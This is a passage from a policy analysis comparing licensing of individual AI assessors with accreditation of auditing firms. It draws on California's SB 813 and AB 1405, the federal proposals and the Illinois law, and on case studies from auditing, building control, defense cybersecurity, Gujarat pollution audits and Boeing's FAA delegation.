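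Governor Gavin Newsom signed what remained of the bill and a companion bill, AB 1405, on September 9, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to decide how auditors apply to become IVOs, what criteria they must meet and how they can lose the status. Applicants must describe the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they have staff with enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and stay free of the client's control. An IVO may charge the developer market rates, as long as its fee does not depend on what it finds. The reasons for suspension or removal that the agency must consider include misleading statements, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

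These criteria describe an organization, although the law's definition of an AI auditor also includes a single person. No developer has to hire an IVO. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary and says it takes effect on January 1.

AB 1405 has more force. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date no unregistered person may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit. The agency can investigate registered auditors, remove them from the registry and refer them for prosecution. SB 813 defines a covered audit as a check of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a group that tests whether a model can help make a weapon would not have to register. The digest mentions a requirement to give the agency certain information but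 no test of competence, so registration will not establish that a person or firm is good at the work.

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, attacked SB 813 for a similar reason. In its letter of August 25, it objected that applicants would not need a minimum amount of experience, a record of successful assessments, accreditation under a recognized international scheme or independently validated methods. The alliance wanted California to build on international accreditation, but it also called any state scheme premature and preferred that companies do their own impact assessments. Its members include OpenAI and Microsoft, which outsiders would assess, and the accounting firm EY, which might well do some of the assessing. The criticism of the criteria is fair, but almost nobody could apply if California required a long record of frontier assessments.

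The federal proposals would make verification compulsory. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, CAISI, the government's AI testing center, would license IVOs, set their qualifications and suspend or revoke their licenses. Each large frontier developer would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year to check its compliance and whether its safety plan is adequate. On July 23 the two introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as drawn from the earlier draft. In their summary, the sponsors promise uniform national standards for independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Neither proposal had become law by early December.

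Anthropic proposed a similar approach in June. Its policy framework, which the Assembly committee quotes, would require developers to use independent evaluators and would have the government explore "a licensing system to qualify evaluators". TechNet, another trade association, told the committee that an IVO bill in Ohio and a pilot program in Connecticut could subject developers to several incompatible sets of rules.

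### Why start with the organization

A frontier assessment needs resources that no individual has. Stan (2026) reported in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for their models, in a single investigation of a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face. A license shows that a person once passed an examination, but an accreditation body can ask whether a firm has enough computing power and whether its servers are safe from thieves.

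But the assessor need not own any of this. OpenAI paid for the credits METR used, and the Illinois Act lets a developer require auditors to read documents on the developer's premises. Three licensed experts with laptops could do a good deal of work under those conditions, but they would depend on the company they were examining for their tools and workplace. A developer that disliked the direction of an investigation could be slow to renew the credits. The argument for accreditation is therefore strongest if the accreditation body requires firms to have their own resources, though this requirement would rule out some of the best small groups.

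Firms can also check their own work. In an American financial audit, a partner from outside the team must review the main judgments and agree before the firm issues its report. An AI auditing firm could similarly have a second expert ask whether the testers gave up too soon. This is easier to require of a firm than of a person. But an outsider can mistake the paperwork of quality control for actual quality control. For example, KPMG's Dutch firm had a training program that ended with tests, and hundreds of people cheated on them.

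Conflicts of interest often lie outside the assessment team. An evaluator may have no shares in a developer and no friends there, while another department of the evaluator's firm earns millions advising the same developer on security. The evaluator may not know about the contract. Desai gives a simpler case, in which a firm reviews controls it helped design. ISO/IEC 17021-1 addresses this by forbidding a certification body to advise clients on the kind of system it certifies, and an accreditation body can check the firm's contracts for compliance.

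Some conflicts of interest are personal, however. An evaluator who hopes to work for the developer next year has a reason to be lenient, whatever the firm's policy. AB 1405 forbids auditors to seek or accept a job with a client while working on its audit, but legislators dropped a provision that would have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterward. Accreditation also leaves the largest conflict in place, since the client still chooses and pays the firm, which in turn pays the accreditation body.

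Insurance is a more modest advantage. A developer or a member of the public harmed by a negligent assessment could not recover much from one evaluator's savings, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certification bodies to have insurance or reserves to cover their liabilities. But engineers in small practices buy professional insurance too. Insurers also have almost no claims history to help them price policies for frontier assessments, and a policy that covered a client's lost sales would cover little of the damage from a catastrophe.

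Supporters also argue that a regulator can watch a few firms more closely than many people. By the British government's count, the country's AI assurance firms have about 24 employees on average. An inspector who spends a month inside one firm can read its files, compare its teams and notice if one manager keeps softening reports. A licensing board usually investigates an individual only after someone complains, and an evaluator's clients are unlikely to complain about a report that was too favorable.

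If there are very few firms, though, the regulator may be afraid to close one. Arthur Andersen lost its clients after prosecutors indicted it in 2002, and since then four firms have audited most large American companies. If only three or four organizations could assess a frontier model, suspending one might leave a developer with no assessor and delay a legally required audit. The regulator would be tempted to accept promises of improvement instead. A licensing board could remove the evaluator responsible and let the firm keep operating.

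All of this assumes that the inspectors have standards to inspect against. The British government ranked accreditation below individual credentials partly because it found too few established standards for AI assurance. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds the more basic problem that it "remains notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. ISO/IEC 42006 does little to help, because it applies to audits of management systems.

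Defenders of accreditation can answer that a standard need not prescribe the test. Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory can use a method it invented if it can show that the method works, and applicants under SB 813 also propose their own. A chemist can show that a method works by measuring a sample whose contents someone else has established. Evaluators of frontier models rarely have such a sample, but an accreditation body could commission a model with a hidden flaw and see whether the applicant finds it. An applicant that found this flaw might still miss one of a kind nobody had anticipated. Until accreditation bodies have such a test, they can vouch for a firm's security, insurance and freedom from obvious conflicts of interest more confidently than for its verdicts on models.

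## The case for requiring both, and the case for requiring neither yet

Some people want governments to require both licences for assessors and accreditation for firms. They argue that an accredited firm can still assign an audit to someone who lacks the skill to do it, and that a licensed assessor can work for a firm that fails to protect its clients' secrets. Others think it is too early to require either, because experts still disagree about what a good assessor of frontier models needs to know.

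### Three schemes that check both

EU law requires larger companies to have their accounts audited every year. National authorities approve both the audit firms and the individuals who carry out audits for them. An individual must pass a university-level examination and complete at least three years of practical training, mostly under an approved auditor or firm. Junior staff can help without approval, but an approved individual must sign the audit report, even when the client's contract is with the firm.

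The firm must use approved individuals for its audits. Approved auditors must also hold most of its voting rights and most of the seats on its management body, which stops outside investors from running it. The firm must give the partner in charge enough staff and resources for the job, which examining the partner could not ensure. At listed companies, banks and insurers, the partner must normally step down after seven years and the firm after ten, because either may grow too close to a client.

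Regulators can punish both an audit firm and its individual auditors. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion on its books probably did not exist. EY's German firm had approved its accounts for years. In 2023 the audit regulator fined the firm €500,000, barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed and similarly important companies, and fined five auditors personally. The firm and its auditors had all been officially approved, so requiring approval for both does not guarantee a good audit.

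In 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a London apartment block with combustible cladding, killed 72 people. England later began vetting both the individuals who work in building control and the organisations that employ them. Building control means checking that designs and construction meet the building regulations, and private firms compete with local councils to do it. The public inquiry concluded in its final report in 2024 that the council surveyor responsible for the tower's refurbishment was overworked and inadequately trained, and knew little about the dangers of the cladding. A test of competence might have revealed the lack of knowledge, but only a check on the employer would have revealed the overwork.

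Since 2024, individuals have had to register as building inspectors to do the core work. They must pass an independent competence assessment, and their registration covers only certain kinds of building, so someone who qualified on houses may not take charge of a hospital. Private firms must also register, and they must take advice from an inspector with the right registration before important decisions, such as issuing a final certificate. The Building Safety Regulator examines the firms' procedures and collects data on their performance. It does not register councils as organizations, but it holds them to the same operating rules.

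The US defense department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program resembles a frontier audit more closely, because its assessors see material that foreign governments would like to steal. Many contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information, such as the design of an aircraft part, need an outside assessment against 110 security requirements every three years. Each assessor must complete training, pass an examination and a background check, and have at least three years of experience in cybersecurity and one in auditing or assessment. A lead assessor needs five years in cybersecurity, five in management and three in auditing or assessment.

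However, assessors cannot sell these assessments independently and must work through an authorized organization. Before an organization is authorized, government assessors test its network security and officials look into any foreign ownership. The organization must put at least two certified assessors on each team and have another, who took no part in the assessment, review the work. It must also supply the computers, because the rules forbid assessors from using their own. Within 27 months, it must earn accreditation under an international standard for inspection bodies.

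An AI version of the defense department's scheme could let an expert in biological risk qualify once and then move between firms, while each firm was responsible for its own servers and contracts. It would also mean two sets of fees and two queues. The defense department can impose those because tens of thousands of contractors want its business, which creates enough work to make becoming an assessor worthwhile. Frontier AI developers would provide much less work.

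### Credentials for people, accreditation for some work

Brundage and colleagues propose a looser version of the double check, an "accreditation program" for both people and organizations. The basic credential for individuals would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Specialists could add endorsements in fields such as biosecurity, cybersecurity, capability evaluation, or alignment, which concerns whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend. An organization could then earn accreditation based on its credentialed staff and its quality management.

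Brundage and colleagues suggest that accreditation of auditing organizations could be compulsory only in certain settings, such as government procurement. A health ministry buying an AI system might accept only audits by accredited organizations, while a private buyer could accept audits from anyone it trusted. People without credentials could still work on audits in limited roles, such as technical analysis. Brundage and colleagues particularly want to train professors and graduate students, who have many of the necessary skills and might welcome the extra income.

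This would keep the field open to newcomers, but it may restrict the wrong roles. In a frontier evaluation, the technical analyst is sometimes the only person who can tell whether a result is meaningful. A lead auditor with a credential in audit methods could therefore sign off on the judgment of an expert who has no credential. Brundage and colleagues also address the recommendation to "the AI evaluation ecosystem" rather than a particular body, so someone would first have to decide who is qualified to examine the auditors.

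### Why a gate may be premature

An examiner has to know the right answers to mark a test. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) pointed out in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* that it was unclear whether an AI auditor should examine the data, the way a developer tests its models, or the company's management, and how good any of these had to be to pass. The researchers also expected rival bodies to sell credentials to auditors and to compete by making them cheaper and quicker to get.

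They proposed a government minimum for training and credentials, so the same worries can support an early requirement as well as a delay. But officials would have to know where to set the minimum. The Center for Democracy and Technology wrote in September 2026 that there was still little agreement about the key risks of AI or how they might arise.

Rules on experience would cause more immediate trouble in such a young field. If an AI scheme copied CMMC's requirements for lead assessors, many of the people who invented today's tests would have to work under someone with a longer career in auditing and less understanding of the models. A fixed syllabus could also go out of date quickly. An evaluator who trained on question-and-answer tests a few years ago would have learned little about testing a model that works for hours on its own.

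Even an established occupation can struggle to get its members through a new competence assessment. In March 2024, weeks before registration became compulsory for building inspectors in England, the regulator gave experienced inspectors another 13 weeks to finish their assessments because so many had yet to do so. England had thousands of inspectors, but far fewer people can competently test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, so losing even ten of them to paperwork would hurt testing capacity.

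These are good reasons to be careful about requiring an examination or a set number of years of experience, but weaker reasons to avoid checking a firm's security or financial ties. People who want to wait also seldom say what should end the wait. One possible test is Brundage and colleagues' suggestion that inspectors could judge an audit by having a separate auditor repeat it with the same access. If capable teams usually reached the same conclusion about the same model, examiners would have a standard for grading candidates, but if they often disagreed, a developer's customers would learn very little from a license.

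### The objections in Illinois

Business groups in Illinois made a related argument, but they objected to the audits themselves, not just to restrictions on who could do them. According to a Capitol News Illinois report carried by CNHI, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, said in committee on May 13, 2026, that he saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbor from being an auditor. Jeremy Kudon, who runs the American Innovators Network, a coalition of small AI companies, objected that audits would be expensive for startups with few or no lawyers. He also complained that Illinois was departing from the framework that California and New York shared.

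Lawmakers amended the bill the following week, taking suggestions from the state's emergency management agency, Senate Republicans, Anthropic and Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation. The amendments clarified who could do the audits and what an audit had to include, added protections for proprietary information, and moved the effective deadline from 2027 to 2028. The trade association TechNet still objected. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told the committee on May 20 that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. The Senate passed the bill the next day by 52 votes to 5.

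Kudon's point about startups is weak, since only developers with more than $500 million in revenue have to hire an auditor. Kudon answered that this would not be much money for long in such a fast-growing industry, which may be true, but a company that size can afford a lawyer. The final Act partly addresses Curran's objection, because its requirement of demonstrated competence should exclude most neighbors, although no official checks the auditor's competence before the developer hires them. Lawmakers did not really answer Linero, since they created a demand for audits and left others to work out the standards in the next year and a half.

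TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade associations made a similar argument against California's AB 1405. In a letter quoted by the Assembly's privacy committee, they called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said auditors should be certified professionals who face consequences for misconduct. They wanted credentials to exist before audits became routine. But a profession with hardly any clients has trouble developing credentials, so requiring credentials first could postpone audits indefinitely.

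### A register instead of an examination

AB 1405 offers a way to start without deciding who is good at auditing AI. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill in February 2025. It stalled in committee that August, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*, but lawmakers revived and passed it in 2026.

Registration becomes compulsory in 2029, but almost anybody will be able to register. According to the final text on CalMatters, applicants must pay a fee and provide their business name and contact details, the California laws under which they do audits, any certifications or accreditations they hold, a description of their services of up to 500 words, and a standard operating procedure. The state will publish all of this information next to a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency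 must keep those reports until ten years after the auditor leaves the register. Within a few years officials should know who does this work, which standards they use and who attracts complaints, which would help them design a license or an accreditation scheme later.

The law covers individuals as well as firms, but its requirements seem designed for firms. A registered auditor must make sure that the people it assigns to an audit "collectively possess" the necessary knowledge and skills. It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the client with material responsibility for what the audit covers.

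The law treats accountants who follow their own profession's rules as meeting its requirements on independence and on the contents of reports. When the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates. California licenses accountants individually and also issues permits to their firms, so AI auditors who are accountants will be checked at both levels, though neither the license nor the permit is evidence that they know anything about AI.

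People who oppose an entry gate often favor disclosure of methods, so that other experts can judge an assessor's work. AB 1405's disclosure requirement weakened as the bill moved through the legislature. The version in *California Assembly Bill AB1405* (California Legislature, 2025) required auditors to describe their procedures in enough detail for a third party to assess whether they followed best practice. Under the final law, an auditor's operating procedure need only refer to the standards the auditor applies and explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. The auditor may redact trade secrets. An audit report must list the audit's limitations, including any important gaps in access, but the auditor gives the report to the client, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

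If assessors fully disclosed their methods for testing frontier models, developers could train a model to pass a published test, and a detailed test for biological weapons might teach a reader something dangerous. An assessor could instead show the full method to a few trusted experts, but someone would have to vet them.

### Leaving the riskiest tests to the government

If the government does the testing itself, it can choose and train its own evaluators without first creating a license for everyone else. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (*Public vs Private Bodies*, 2024) studied nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, mostly in the United States, to work out which parts of the job suit a public body. They found that governments tend to be more involved where information is sensitive, risks are uncertain, claims are costly to verify, and a failure could badly hurt outsiders. In aviation,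 public bodies help design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence on security, and the government judges only the auditors.

Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take part directly in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private firms, under public oversight, would conduct most governance and security audits, as well as tests that only send a model questions and study its answers. The study describes how governments divide the work but does not measure which division produces the best audits, so it supports the recommendation only indirectly.

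England and the US defense department divide the work in much this way. In England, the Building Safety Regulator handles building control for tall apartment blocks itself, so the builder of a new tower cannot choose a lenient inspector. Under the defense department's CMMC program, government assessors examine the contractors that need the highest level of protection. Both governments rely on private firms for lower-risk work, but neither trusts the combination of licensed assessors and accredited firms enough to use it for everything.

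Government testing can be slow, though. In 2025 many builders of tall blocks waited far longer than the regulator's 12-week target for approval. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body for advanced AI might need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU. It would have to recruit many of them from the same small group of experts as private assessors and developers.

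### What the federal proposals would license

Members of Congress have borrowed from several of these approaches. The clearest federal plan to license assessors is still the draft Great American AI Act, which would license verification organizations but not the people who work for them. IAPP's *A view from DC* called the draft's audit requirement a dramatic expansion of the one in Illinois. The draft's successor, the FRONTIER Act, would vary duties by the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance.

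Representative Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and two rival bills have appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three on December 4. Under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would establish a system of evaluations, and the government could block dangerous models. The paper describes the FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would license advanced models, and developers would need approval before releasing them. Such a license would not by itself show whether the people who tested the model were competent.

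The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which comes close to what Stein and colleagues recommend. Maloy said the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check developers' work (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The announcement lists no qualifications for those outsiders, either as individuals or as organizations. The sponsors were still asking experts to comment on the text, so they have time to add some.

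Anthropic has moved away from licensing evaluators. In its June policy framework, it asked the government to explore licensing and to fund "nascent organizations seeking to become evaluators", which suggests that it was thinking of licenses for organizations. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that by October the company was circulating a draft bill in Congress under which evaluators would need no license. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and attributed this to the company's business interests. Because evaluation methods are so unsettled, leaving evaluators unlicensed is easier to defend than that criticism suggests. But Anthropic is one of the companies that would need an evaluator, and without licensing, the developer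 would presumably be the first to judge whether an evaluator is fit, as in Illinois.

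## Which model better protects independence from the developer

A developer that chooses its own assessor can look for a lenient one. It may also pay the assessor, decide how much of the model the assessor sees, and offer the assessor's staff their next jobs. Accrediting firms does more to limit the influence of payment, and licensing individuals does more to limit the influence of future jobs, but neither does much to limit the developer's control over selection or access.

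### Four ways to depend on a developer

Under either model, the developer can still hire the most agreeable licensed assessor or accredited firm. Preventing this requires someone other than the developer to choose the assessor or firm. A credential would help indirectly, because a regulator that assigned assessors would need a list of qualified ones.

An accreditation body can check a firm's contracts for side business with the developer and for fees that depend on the findings, which Illinois already forbids. A licensing board could punish an individual for taking such a fee but would rarely see the firm's accounts. Neither body can do much about the small number of clients. A firm that audited only the six companies that made promises to the White House would earn an average of about 17 percent of its fees from each. Under EU rules, an auditor that earns 15 percent of its fees from one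 listed company for three years in a row must discuss the threat to its independence with that company's audit committee.

Control over access gives a developer a less visible kind of influence, since it can respond to a critical report by showing the assessor less next time. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites research arguing that people who rely on the industry's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might make them lose access, even if nobody censors them. In the 12 African evaluation projects the paper examines, teams that designed their own tests but relied on others for computing, data or funding never had more than partial independence. The sample is small, and few of these projects resemble a frontier safety test, but METR relies on developers' credits in a similar way.

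A law can entitle an assessor to see a model, but a license or accreditation does not. Draft EU enforcement rules would let the European Commission inspect a model's weights and have every level of access that the developer gives its employees, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI. Where no such law exists, an assessor can negotiate access with the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends settling access rights before a review begins, so that the developer cannot restrict them when the assessor wants to follow up a worrying result. Such a contract protects the current assessment, but the developer can still choose not to invite the assessor back.

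Licensing can restrict an assessor's next job more effectively than accreditation can. A licensing board could forbid license holders to join a developer for a year after assessing it, and the ban would still apply if they moved to another auditing firm. An accredited firm can put a similar clause in its employment contracts, but it may not want to sue a former employee who now works for its largest client. The licensing board's ban would need to be enforced with a fine, though, because an assessor who joined a developer's staff would no longer need a license.

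### When honesty pays

Suppose an assessor finds that a model gives more help with biological weapons than its developer admitted, and considers describing the result in softer words. The assessor would gain F by doing so, such as a bonus or a renewed contract, but would lose L if somebody found out, which happens with probability p. The average loss from softening the result is therefore pL, and the assessor is better off being honest when pL exceeds F. The numbers in this table are invented.

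| Assessor | Gain from softening (F) | Chance of being caught (p) | Loss if caught (L) | Average loss (pL) | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried employee without a license | $20,000 | 10% | $60,000 | $6,000 | No |
| Licensed employee | $20,000 | 10% | $300,000 | $30,000 | Yes |
| Accredited firm with a large client | $3 million | 10% | $20 million | $2 million | No |

If caught, the unlicensed employee would lose a job but could find another. The licensed employee would also lose $240,000 in future earnings that depend on the license. The firm would lose its accreditation and $20 million in future profits, but the client is worth enough to make the risk profitable. Honesty would be the more profitable choice only if the chance of being caught exceeded 33 percent for the unlicensed employee, about 7 percent for the licensed one and 15 percent for the firm.

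Small changes reverse these results. Suppose a favorable report makes the licensed employee 10 percentage points more likely to get a job with the developer, and that the job is worth an extra $500,000 over several years. The report is worth another $50,000 to the employee on average, which raises F to $70,000, well above the average loss of $30,000. The firm could create much the same incentive by paying a $50,000 bonus, a small part of the $3 million it wants to protect. A license therefore gives weak protection when the employer gains from a soft report.

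Accreditation can also improve the firm's incentives. If an accreditation rule barred the firm from selling the client anything except the audit, and this cut F to $1 million, the firm would do better by reporting honestly. The same would be true if random re-inspections doubled the chance of being caught to 20 percent, because the average loss would rise to $4 million. The unlicensed employee would still gain from softening the report at that rate. Accreditation improves the firm's incentives most when the accreditation body limits how much the firm can earn from a client or checks for bad work.

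The calculation leaves out conscience, which keeps many assessors honest even when dishonesty would earn them more. It also assumes that people care only about average outcomes. A person may fear a 10 percent chance of losing a career much more than the $30,000 figure suggests, while a large firm can treat the same odds as a routine business expense. The gain usually arrives this year, whereas exposure may come years later or not at all. An assessor who depends on a client may also come to believe the milder interpretation without weighing F against L.

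### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when auditors' incentives change but their credentials stay the same. The four economists worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many highly polluting factories had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times to measure air and water pollution and reported to the regulator.

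Gujarat's regulator already certified audit teams, whose four members needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and recertified them every two years. It could also decertify auditors for false reports, and a firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row. But the factories chose and paid their auditors. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, then worth roughly $480, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were apparently saving money by skipping some measurements.

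The experiment covered 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. The researchers left about half of them under the old system and changed several things at once for the rest. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, paying 35,000 rupees per audit to the least accurate quarter of auditors and 52,500 to the most accurate half.

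Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements, known as back-checks, found that 59 percent of factories exceeded it. Many false readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings falsely showed compliance. The new arrangement made such readings about 80 percent less likely.

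Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories with the new arrangement, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. The worst polluters made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the factories where the researchers had assigned and paid them. The firms had the same certification in both groups, so certification cannot explain the difference. This suggests that how assessors are chosen, paid and checked may matter more to their honesty than either a license or an accreditation. The result does not show that credentials are useless, because the researchers used only auditors from the regulator's certified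 list.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not separate the effects of each one. Auditors' readings rose sharply when accuracy pay began, which suggests that it helped, but every auditor in the new system got it at the same time, so something else may have caused the rise. The researchers also warn that the back-checkers might start to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

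Back-checks would be harder to do in AI than in Gujarat, where a second team could measure the same chimney with the same equipment, typically 10 days later. A second team of AI evaluators could rerun a fixed set of questions, but the first team may have chosen the questions badly, and the two teams might reasonably disagree about that. Back-checks are better suited to a compliance audit like the one in Illinois. A back-checker could pick a few of the tests that a developer promised to run, ask for the records and compare them with what the auditor reported.

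Random assignment would also need some changes. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. With only a handful of AI assessors, a random draw might send cybersecurity specialists to test for biological risk. A regulator could instead choose from the assessors qualified for each job. It would probably want to keep them in place for several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest when auditors need time to learn about the client.

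The central pool would be the easiest part to copy. An article in Tech Policy Press proposed that frontier developers pay into a common assessment fund, with the first money coming through the Frontier Model Forum. That would break the link between one developer and one assessor, but the Forum, which is the developers' own association, might then influence who got the money. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that companies should pay without choosing who evaluates them. Some members of this group work for organizations that evaluate AI and could benefit from such a fund, but the Gujarat results support the idea.

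### From individual designees to Boeing's own unit

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first delegated some of its work to individuals and later to organizations. It has never had enough engineers to check every part of every new airplane, so for decades it appointed individual engineers, called designees, to approve designs on its behalf. Many were paid employees of the manufacturer, but the FAA chose them, supervised their work and could end their appointments.

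In 2005 the FAA adopted a rule that let it delegate this work to a whole company through the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) program. The company set up a unit and chose the employees who would act for the FAA. These employees now reported mainly to managers at the company, while the FAA oversaw the unit as a whole. Boeing received its authorization in 2009 and used it during the certification of the 737 MAX.

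Two Boeing 737 MAX airplanes crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, as American Machinist reported. In both cases, flight-control software acted on a faulty sensor reading and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which its Democratic majority staff published in 2020, described several occasions when Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf failed to alert the agency to possible safety problems. Congressional investigators also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the responding employees who did this work said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

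The pressure extended beyond the 737 MAX program. According to Insurance Journal (2020), the FAA proposed fines after alleging that at least four managers at Boeing's South Carolina factory had pressured or interfered with people doing the agency's work. A whistleblower told the Senate Commerce Committee that they had to test General Electric engines for the FAA while also being responsible for getting the engines ready to pass. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that Boeing's arrangements "do not ensure ODA personnel are adequately independent", as quoted in Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

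Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which in effect kept the delegation to organizations but restored a check on each individual. Since 2022, companies that design aircraft have had to get the FAA's approval for each new member of their units. The Act prohibits managers from interfering with members' work and allows the FAA to fine those who do. Interference includes giving a member other duties that conflict with the work for the FAA, as the engine whistleblower described. The Act also bars companies from stopping members from talking to the FAA.

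The changes did not remove the pressure. In 2021, after the Act had passed but before its approval rule took effect, the FAA told Boeing that its culture appeared to make it hard for unit members to communicate openly with the agency, according to Stars and Stripes (2021). The Act also required an expert review, which the FAA published in February 2024. The experts conducted more than 250 interviews and found that some unit members doubted Boeing's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. By then, Boeing had reorganized the unit to give managers fewer chances to interfere, but the experts thought managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough decisions. The agency accepted all 53 of the experts' recommendations, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). That October, the DOT Office of Inspector General's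 *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found that the agency was still struggling to deal with allegations of undue pressure in Boeing's manufacturing.

This history gives some support to licensing individuals. When the FAA stopped appointing individuals, it lost a direct connection with the people doing its work, and Congress thought the connection worth restoring. But the manufacturer often employed the earlier designees too, and no experiment compared the pressure on engineers under the two systems. Boeing also failed to tell the FAA about the consequences of changes to the flight-control software, and even an assessor under no pressure may miss what a company conceals.

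Boeing's unit was also part of Boeing, while an accredited AI auditing firm would be a separate company. The aviation case is more relevant to "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a developer with much the same access as its employees. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to bring in such evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing the evaluators' findings have already begun. Unlike Boeing's engineers, these evaluators have an outside employer, so the developer cannot cut their salaries directly, but it can still complain to that employer or end the contract. A ban on interference and a protected right to talk to a regulator would help them whether they held licenses or worked for an accredited firm.

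### How AI evaluators manage conflicts now

On December 4, 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Transluce, a nonprofit research group, says on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the Forum, and describes AEF-1 as a standard and checklist. AEF-1 sets conditions for an evaluation rather than qualifications for the evaluator. According to Adan and colleagues' summary, an evaluator should at least be able to send the model open-ended queries and ideally be able to study its inner workings. The evaluator also needs enough computing power and time, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of the results.

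SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon, helped develop the standard and has published its own principles for following it. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before their release. SecureBio sometimes asks a company to pay for an assessment and sometimes takes no money, and it discloses which in its public reports. It refuses funding that depends on the results and does not let developers have organizational or financial control over its work.

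The principles also limit the developer's influence over what the public reads. SecureBio shows its report to the developer before publication. The developer may identify confidential business information for removal but may not remove results because they are unfavorable. If anything is removed, SecureBio states whether the removal materially affects its conclusions. Where it can disclose results, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's to keep the developer from quoting the findings out of context.

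SecureBio also keeps some test questions entirely private and compares a model's performance on them with its performance on the others. A model that does much better on questions the developer could have seen may have learned from them in training. SecureBio withholds the answers to its other private tests and reports only summary scores, so that developers cannot work on individual questions. These rules are sensible, but an outsider has to trust SecureBio to follow them. An accreditation body could check by reading SecureBio's contracts and comparing its draft reports with the published versions.

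METR says it relies on donations for funding. It also takes access and tokens from developers. It has a conflict-of-interest policy and discloses any conflicts it cannot resolve. In the framework that Adan and colleagues use, philanthropic grants leave the evaluator in control while the money lasts, but credits from a provider give only partial control because the provider can withdraw them. By that measure, METR depends less on developers to pay its staff than to run its tests.

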